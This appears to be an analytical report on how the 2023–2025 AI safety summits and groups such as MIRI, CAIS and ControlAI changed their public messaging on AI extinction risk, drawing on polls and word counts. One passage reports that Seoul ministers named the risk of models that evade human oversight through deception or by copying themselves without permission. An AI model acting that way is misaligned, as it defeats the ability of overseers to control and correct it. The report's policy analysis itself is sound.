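| Date | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| China signed | Yes | No | Yes |
| US and UK signed | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the texts contains the word "extinction". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, came closest. In it, the countries said that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that appears in the EU AI Act too.

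The leaders in Seoul signed a more general text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which mentions only a "broad range of risks". Their ministers were far more specific the next day. In the statement reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they said severe risks could come from models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, or from models that evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission.

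The Paris signatories promised to address only one risk, that of disinformation and similar threats to "information integrity". The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) deals mostly with access to AI, jobs, energy and help for developing countries.

Counts of a few words in each text show the same pattern. The counts exclude titles, headings and lists of signatories, and "risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based".

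| Word | Bletchley | Seoul, leaders | Seoul, ministers | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 12 | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| Risk | 18 | 4 | 22 | 1 |
| Catastrophic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Innovation | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Inclusive | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Approximate length in words | 1,135 | 680 | 1,600 | 800 |

In the leaders' texts alone, mentions of risk fell from 16 per thousand words at Bletchley to 6 in Seoul and about 1 in Paris. If both Seoul texts are counted, the Seoul figure is 11 per thousand (26 mentions in about 2,280 words), and more than two-thirds of the fall came after Seoul. "Safety" was slightly more frequent in Seoul than at Bletchley, and two of its four uses in Paris refer to what the earlier summits had done.

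The word "innovation" was only slightly more frequent in the Paris statement than in the Bletchley Declaration, and "inclusive" was about as frequent in both. The Paris negotiators changed the text mainly by leaving out risk. Word counts are a crude measure, and a government can sign a statement about catastrophic risk without acting on it.

### What Seoul added for safety

On 21 May 2024, four days after Jan Leike said that safety at OpenAI had taken a back seat to products, OpenAI and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The others included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* sets out what they promised:

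- to publish a framework for measuring the risks of their most advanced models;
- to define when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless they reduced it;
- not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

The last promise was a conditional version of what the pause letter, which few people at the leading companies signed, had demanded fourteen months earlier. It was much weaker because each company would set its own limits, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and no law would punish a company for breaking its promise. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that governments would also have to regulate. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

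Ten countries and the EU also agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Britain had set up the first, with £100 million of initial funding, and the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed. The institutes were to share information about models' capabilities and risks and to monitor safety incidents, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*.

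Ministers at the Seoul summit planned to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

Axios declared the doomers beaten that same month, but it was describing Silicon Valley. Governments were still building institutions to deal with AI risk, which fits Peters and Hogwood's finding that government activity often outlasts public concern.

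Some participants, however, already saw a change of emphasis. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere and signed the Seoul commitments, said he was encouraged that Britain and the industry had turned since Bletchley to "the most pressing concerns", which he said included disinformation, data security and bias. This position was not new for Gomez, who had dismissed debates about extinction as a waste of time in June 2023.

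### Why the agenda widened

The summits were likely to broaden after such a narrow start. The British organisers had deliberately left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and limited the meeting to about 100 participants. Critics had objected to the focus on "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier" an "undefinable moving-target term" that let existing models escape regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Kamala Harris made a similar point in a London speech the week of the summit, about people whom AI was already harming.

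Poorer countries had other priorities as well. Pouget (2024) wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, that many countries worried most about missing out on AI's opportunities. Of the 58 signatory countries listed by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), 36 had not been represented at Bletchley, and the number of African signatories rose from three to seven.

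The Seoul ministers covered loss of control as well as jobs and development, so making room for jobs and development did not require dropping it. France's own interests do more to explain why it was left out.

In March 2024 a government-appointed commission delivered a report on French AI policy. The commission largely dismissed the risks of the most advanced models as hype, according to Pouget, and suggested that others were using those risks to justify barriers that protected the dominant companies, most of them American. One example was an American rule requiring cloud companies to report foreigners who trained powerful models. The commission saw this rule as an attempt to slow other countries down and spy on their industries.

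France had an AI industry to protect. Mistral, recently valued at $2 billion, relied heavily on open models, and France had almost caused the EU AI Act to fail by trying to weaken its rules for powerful models. President Emmanuel Macron had long wanted Europe to be independent of both America and China. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who attended the summit week, also put French ambition first among the causes of the change.

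The organisers of the two summits also held different beliefs about AI risk. Matt Clifford, one of two officials who represented the British prime minister in preparing Bletchley, had warned in 2023 that AI might soon threaten many lives. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the Paris summit, who had co-chaired the French commission, saw no evidence that AI could escape human control. She thought Bletchley had taken place in a moment of science fiction, when ChatGPT was new. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," she said in The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation*.

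The British change of government matters less than it may seem, because the summits' new name came first. In May 2024, the leaders at Seoul were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit". The summits lost a sponsor that July when Rishi Sunak, who had started them and had made AI safety a personal cause, lost the general election. France had been in line to host since Bletchley, as the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records.

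### Paris in February 2025

Investment dominated the announcements in Paris. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion fund for Europe. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, complained that the hosts had "excised" discussion of risk. Participating organisations hurriedly arranged sessions on security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Delegates heard from the opening address onwards that existential risk was science fiction, and those who wanted to discuss the new International AI Safety Report had to do so in a back room.

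US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could cripple a growing industry. His speech is the best-known expression of the new mood, but it can't have produced the Paris statement. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that the EU's member states had approved the text on 6 February, five days before he spoke.

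The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement, Business Standard reported. Vance objected to regulation, whereas the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Britain's objection was closer to the complaint that Paris had neglected serious dangers, so its refusal should not be counted as a vote against safety.

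According to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), Bengio said that science showed major risks on a timescale that required world leaders to take them much more seriously, and that the Paris summit had missed the opportunity. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, thought the right people were having the right conversations, even if the official results did not show progress.

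An analysis by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, called the Paris summit a success and praised it for rebalancing a debate that Bletchley had tilted towards risk. The summit's text partly supports this, since it sets up a network to study AI's effect on jobs and welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use. But RUSI found discussion of present harms "notably muted" too, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rebalancing.

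Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* argued that politicians had never wanted to endorse fears of extinction but were afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted "AI safety" as a conveniently vague term. If so, governments in Paris stopped pretending to share those fears. This may be true of some of them, but it fits the Seoul ministers badly, because they mentioned models that deceive people and copy themselves, which they had no need to do if they wanted to stay vague.

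The Paris statement contains no thresholds and doesn't mention the ministers' plan for them. Its signatories only "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits.

### Whether the summits affected attention

The Paris summit came too late to explain the fade in public concern. YouGov had found its lowest level of concern about extinction two months earlier, and the figure had hardly changed by early March 2025, less than four weeks after the summit. A drop of more than about four points between those two polls would be hard to reconcile with their results. The plans for the summit were visible from the spring of 2024, but mainly to specialists, and probably few voters knew its title before it took place.

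Bletchley is a useful comparison because its organisers put loss of control on the agenda. Heads of government and famous executives attended, and the British press covered it. But less than three weeks later, YouGov found Americans slightly less concerned than in April. Concern might have fallen further without the summit, and a British poll would be a better test. Still, if a summit about loss of control did not visibly raise concern, one that avoided the subject probably didn't lower it much.

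The agenda may have influenced press coverage more than public worry. A summit gives reporters a reason to write about the topics on its agenda, so governments that drop extinction from the agenda also remove a regular occasion for stories about it. No published count compares coverage of the three meetings, though a weekly breakdown of the articles Allaham and colleagues studied would allow a comparison of Bletchley with Seoul. That comparison would have to account for other news, because the Seoul summit opened during OpenAI's dispute with Scarlett Johansson.

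Governments may instead have changed the agenda because the public had stopped caring. Bouverot's remark about a science fiction moment gives this some support, since an organiser who thought the excitement had passed had less reason to plan for it. But Pouget warned in July 2024 that public and expert opinion in France both favoured caution, and that the French government would have to contend with them. French officials seem to have followed their industrial policy more than their voters, so the Paris agenda is good evidence of what the host wanted but not of how worried people were.

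Later events also suggest that the summits' agenda and public concern can move separately. India organised the next summit, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, as a direct follow-up to Paris, according to Fondation France-Asie's *Interview Nouveaux Regards with Clara Chappaz*. The official agenda had not returned to Bletchley's narrow focus, yet by spring 2026 Americans' concern about extinction was almost back to its April 2023 level.

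## How AI safety organisations changed what they said in public

As governments shifted their focus from AI safety to opportunity, the organisations behind the best-known warnings of 2023 also changed their public messages, though not all in the same direction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, became blunter. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, turned to legislation. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, began a campaign against deepfakes while continuing to warn about extinction.

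### MIRI's turn to public warning

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They soon decided this would be dangerous, and for most of the next two decades MIRI did technical research on how to make such AI safe. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably now matter more than research. It thought the research was going too slowly to prevent human extinction, and the public had taken the warnings more seriously than it expected. Yudkowsky's article had been *Time*'s most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum in 2023, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had opened by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe.

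MIRI then set out its communications strategy in a blog post dated 29 May 2024 (MIRI, 2024). It aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI mainly wanted to reach policymakers, but also their advisers, especially on national security, and the voters they want to please. As a smaller step, it asked governments and AI companies to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical ability to halt dangerous projects if they later chose to.

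MIRI gave three reasons for being blunt. It claimed that many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but gave the public a "watered-down version". It also argued that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that lawmakers would agree to something as drastic as a worldwide shutdown only if they understood that everyone would die without one.

One MIRI staff member disagreed in a footnote to the January post, arguing that MIRI was still best at research. She expected technical evidence aimed at regulators, government scientists and AI companies to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

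MIRI had published little under the new strategy by the end of the year. Mitch, a member of its communications team, wrote in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that he found the volume of its output disappointing. He attributed this partly to very high standards of accuracy, which were hard to meet in writing for a general audience. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported that it had spent the year hiring and training staff, and that a book and an introductory guide were still in preparation.

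### The Center for AI Safety's move to legislation

The extinction statement did not call for legislation, but a year later the Center for AI Safety's new political arm was co-sponsoring SB 1047. The political arm held a launch event in Washington in July 2024, where a Democratic senator and a Republican congressman gave the main speeches. The Center for AI Safety's review of the year, *AISN #45* (2024), says the political arm helped win $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute and that more than 4,000 supporters phoned Governor Newsom's office to ask him to sign SB 1047.

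The review never uses the word "extinction". The center describes its mission as reducing "societal-scale risks", the 2023 statement's term for pandemics and nuclear war. The omission is weak evidence of a softer message, since MIRI doesn't use the word in its communications strategy either, and there it warns that AI will "kill everyone, including their children". But the center was now addressing legislators, and it chose its arguments for them. In 2025 it published a strategy paper on superintelligence, which the director of its political arm, the CAIS Action Fund, recommended as a way to "ensure U.S. leadership".

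### Campaigns against deepfakes

The Future of Life Institute launched its Campaign to Ban Deepfakes in February 2024. The institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* cited an increase of over 400 percent in sexual deepfakes between 2022 and 2023, a 3,000 percent increase in deepfake fraud, and the risk to elections. The institute wanted laws that would also hold the developers of the underlying AI models responsible. Its allies included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women.

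Developers' responsibility was also central to SB 1047, so a campaign about deepfakes could win allies for rules on larger dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) claims that the campaign played an "instrumental role" in supporting the bill, but doesn't explain how.

The Future of Life Institute continued to warn about extinction while it campaigned against deepfakes. The newsletter that announced the campaign, *FLI x The Elders, and #BanDeepfakes*, opened with a separate open letter calling on governments to address the existential risk from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute wrote the letter with The Elders, a group of former world leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. The institute also ran a contest for creative work on the risks of superintelligence, which drew over 180 entries, according to its *2024 in Review* (2024).

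The campaign group ControlAI changed course more sharply. In October 2023 it lobbied the Bletchley summit not to endorse "responsible scaling policies", AI companies' own rules for continuing to build larger models. It then campaigned against exempting powerful models from the EU AI Act. From December 2023 to June 2024 it worked on deepfakes. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* lists a coalition "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere" and 64 British legislators who backed a ban.

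ControlAI returned to the subject of extinction on 7 October 2024 with *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), which set out a three-phase plan for policymakers. Countries would first pass laws to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. They would then build international institutions to stop anyone from breaking with this policy, and finally develop powerful AI that people could control.

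Readers of *A Narrow Path* on an online forum were sympathetic but critical. One checked the introduction and judged about half its claims accurate. Another thought the proposed ban on AIs improving other AIs would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The paper's writers replied that the ban covered only systems that developers produce by mathematical optimisation. The reader answered that this describes nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT.

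Safety organisations also supported an open letter on deepfakes in February 2024. It called for criminal penalties for people who make or spread harmful deepfakes, and had more than 850 signatories by 23 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024). PR Newswire's *More than 300 international experts release open letter* names the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI among the groups that helped to prepare or promote it. People who feared extinction from AI therefore helped to put deepfakes in the news that winter, which may have reduced coverage of extinction.

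### Protests and quiet policy work

PauseAI held street protests to press its demand for a halt. MIRI had decided against organising protests because they didn't suit its strengths, though some of its staff took part in them as individuals. Writing in Techdirt, Nirit Weiss-Blatt noted that PauseAI and StopAI, another protest group, both called themselves non-violent and forbade "even joking about violence", a warning Weiss-Blatt thought their followers needed.

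Other groups worked mostly with officials and institutions. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* describes the group's mission as helping "institutions make better AI governance decisions", and reports that demand for this work had never been greater. Such groups can influence rules without appearing in the news, so they could grow even as public attention fell.

Organisations also had a reason to keep their distance from effective altruism after the FTX and OpenAI scandals, but journalists still mentioned the connection. Politico introduced the Center for AI Policy as "a nonprofit with ties to the effective altruism movement", in a passage that the center reproduced (Center for AI Policy, 2024). It is hard to tell how many groups distanced themselves on purpose, because saying so would have drawn attention to the connection.

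### What news items do to awareness

Experiments can partly test whether blunt warnings work. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of the danger, showed 350 Americans one of seven news items about AI and extinction, with 50 people seeing each item. Before and after, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century, estimated the chance of extinction from AI, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

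| News item | Participants more aware afterwards | Change in average estimate | Change in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | +8 points | +1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | +9 points | +1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | +9 points | +1.3 |
| *Time*, by Yudkowsky | 48% | +11 points | +1.3 |
| *Time*, by Barten and Yampolskiy | – | +4 points | +1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | +4 points | +0.9 |
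| Fox News, video | about 30% | +8 points | +0.7 |

Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown did about as well as the most effective of the other items. This is some evidence that bluntness doesn't put readers off, at least on first reading. The Observatory suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust, which would explain the low figures for Fox News. But with 50 people per item, even the 22-point gap between *The Economist* and Fox News is only just larger than its 19-point margin of error.

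The study had no control group, and anyone who has just read an article about AI is likely to think of AI when asked about extinction a few minutes later. The measured increases may therefore be too large, and they could have disappeared within a week. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which had a control group, headlines about extinction also made readers take the risk more seriously.

The Observatory has opened several surveys by asking people for the three most likely causes of extinction, before showing them any news. Otto reports that the share who named AI rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in the latest survey. He calls the method rough because some participants didn't take the questions seriously. He doesn't consider the 24 percent "a very meaningful number" by itself, but he is more confident that awareness is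 rising.

The 24 percent figure is closer to a measure of how readily the risk comes to mind than of how many Americans have heard of it. Someone may know about the risk and still consider nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid more likely. Nobody mentions AI to the participants first, which makes the series especially useful for judging whether attention faded. Each survey had about 300 participants, so the three-point rise between April 2023 and April 2024 is within the margin of error of more than five points, but a large fall is unlikely. AI probably came to mind nearly as often in 2024 as a year earlier, if not more often, although YouGov found less concern. However, the Observatory could have missed a higher peak after the extinction statement, and its participants came from an online panel that may not resemble the country.

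### The case for concrete harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

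In its simplest form, the score for a message in such a test is

s = (B − W) / N

where *B* is the number of times people picked it as most compelling, *W* is the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and *N* is the number of times they saw it. A message that 1,000 people saw, and that 200 of them picked as best and 350 as worst, would score −0.15. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, messages about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

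Chance can't easily explain this order, because each message appeared about

1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,500

times. The weakness is that only three messages represented each theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled the mental health average well down, and without it that theme scored about zero. Three badly chosen sentences could have done the same to existential risk. The result was also less uniform than the abstract suggests. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

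The method can only rank the 18 messages against each other, so one theme would have come last whether all of them would have moved people to write to their representative or none would. Nobody in the test had to sign or send anything. The study is therefore decent evidence that Americans find warnings about jobs and children more compelling than the particular extinction warnings it tested, but it doesn't show that warnings about extinction fail.

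### Worn out, or quiet too soon

Trippenbach and colleagues think that extinction has been tried for long enough as a public message, since three years of prominence have not produced mass mobilisation. They suggest this is because reminders of death make people defensive, people underestimate exponential growth, and nobody can relate an AI takeover to their own experience. These explanations come from other areas of psychology, and the message test included no check on whether they explain its results.

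The researchers acknowledge a counterexample in *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect opinion and policy. They reply that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, so the danger did not seem remote. By the same reasoning, warnings about AI should become more effective once something has gone wrong. That fits the enormous response to Jacob Coxon in September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

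A narrower objection is that extreme certainty damages credibility. One reader of Mitch's post argued that "if we build it we all die" lets critics mock the people who say it. He thought it would be enough to say that experts disagree and that nobody should build such AI without knowing whether it is safe. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI states its own view and that people had already tried the consensus approach with the extinction statement. A different reader, commenting on MIRI's strategy, pointed to Yudkowsky's poor record of predicting how AI would develop. Yudkowsky's defence is that end points are easier to predict than the steps towards them. Another commenter supported him, noting that people can reasonably predict the climate in 2100 but not the weather in two months.

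MIRI believed that the public had hardly heard the full message. If many insiders were holding back, the public could not have grown tired of hearing from them. In its May 2024 strategy, MIRI asked people who had long worried about AI in private to start talking to friends and family. Coxon's case gives this view some support, because his warning spread much further once colleagues agreed with it under their own names.

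The Center for AI Safety's newsletter list tripled during 2024 to more than 24,000 subscribers, while the Future of Life Institute's grew only from about 42,000 in February to 43,000 in December. Neither list's growth suggests that committed followers were losing interest, but subscribers are the people least likely to tire of the subject, so the figures are weak evidence about anyone else.

Part of the disagreement comes from different intended audiences. Trippenbach and colleagues want large numbers of people to put pressure on politicians. They cite *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, as something that won media attention without moving the public to act. But a message that fails as a mass campaign can still reach people in power, which was MIRI's main aim. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

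Support for one kind of AI rule may not carry over to another. Trippenbach and colleagues expect worry about jobs and children to create demand for measures against AI risks in general. Otto doubts that a majority would yet support regulation aimed at preventing extinction rather than job loss. A voter who fears unemployment might be satisfied with money for retraining, and a ban on deepfakes wouldn't require anyone to test whether people can control a model.

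### Whether quieter messages came before the fade

The dates show that quieter messaging did not start the decline in attention. The table lists what organisations were doing alongside YouGov's figures for concern about extinction.

| Date | Public campaigns at the time | Concerned about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | The pause letter and Yudkowsky's article have just appeared | 46% |
| November 2023 | ControlAI is campaigning on EU rules for powerful models | 43% |
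| March 2024 | ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute are campaigning on deepfakes | 39% |
| December 2024 | *A Narrow Path* is out, but MIRI's book is not | 36% |
| June 2025 | ControlAI is campaigning on superintelligence | 43% |

ControlAI's move to deepfakes in December 2023 is the earliest clear change of subject, and concern and Google searches had already fallen by then. Any apparent link in the later rows between rising concern and campaigners returning to the subject of extinction is probably a coincidence, since few Americans can have heard of ControlAI.

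The organisations don't seem to have been reacting to the decline in public interest either. None of them gave it as a reason, though they might have been reluctant to admit that people had stopped listening. MIRI changed direction because interest had been higher than it expected. The most explicit argument for talking about everyday harms instead of extinction dates from November 2025, when concern in YouGov's polls had already begun to recover.

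By saying less, the organisations could still have kept attention low once it had fallen. The pause letter, Yudkowsky's article and the extinction statement all came out in the spring of 2023, and nothing from the same three organisations made comparable news in 2024. MIRI, the most outspoken of the three, said less in public while it prepared to speak out. In a reply to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of its communications team wrote that MIRI's change of direction was much of the reason 2024 "looked quieter, from the outside, than 2023".

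To find out how much this mattered, researchers could split the coverage into two parts:

articles = warnings × articles per warning

Suppose AI safety organisations issued 20 warnings in 2023 and each led to 30 articles, for a total of 600, and that the total fell to 300 in 2024. The drop could have happened because the organisations issued only 10 warnings, each of which still led to 30 articles. It could also have happened because editors lost interest, so that another 20 warnings led to only 15 articles each.

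Nobody has published such a count, but the number of people who signed open letters is weak evidence. The letter that the Future of Life Institute wrote with The Elders drew nearly 4,000 signatures, about an eighth of the pause letter's 31,810, although it too had famous supporters. That looks more like the public responding less to each warning. However, the letter also covered four dangers at once and made no demand as striking as a six-month pause, which may partly explain the gap.
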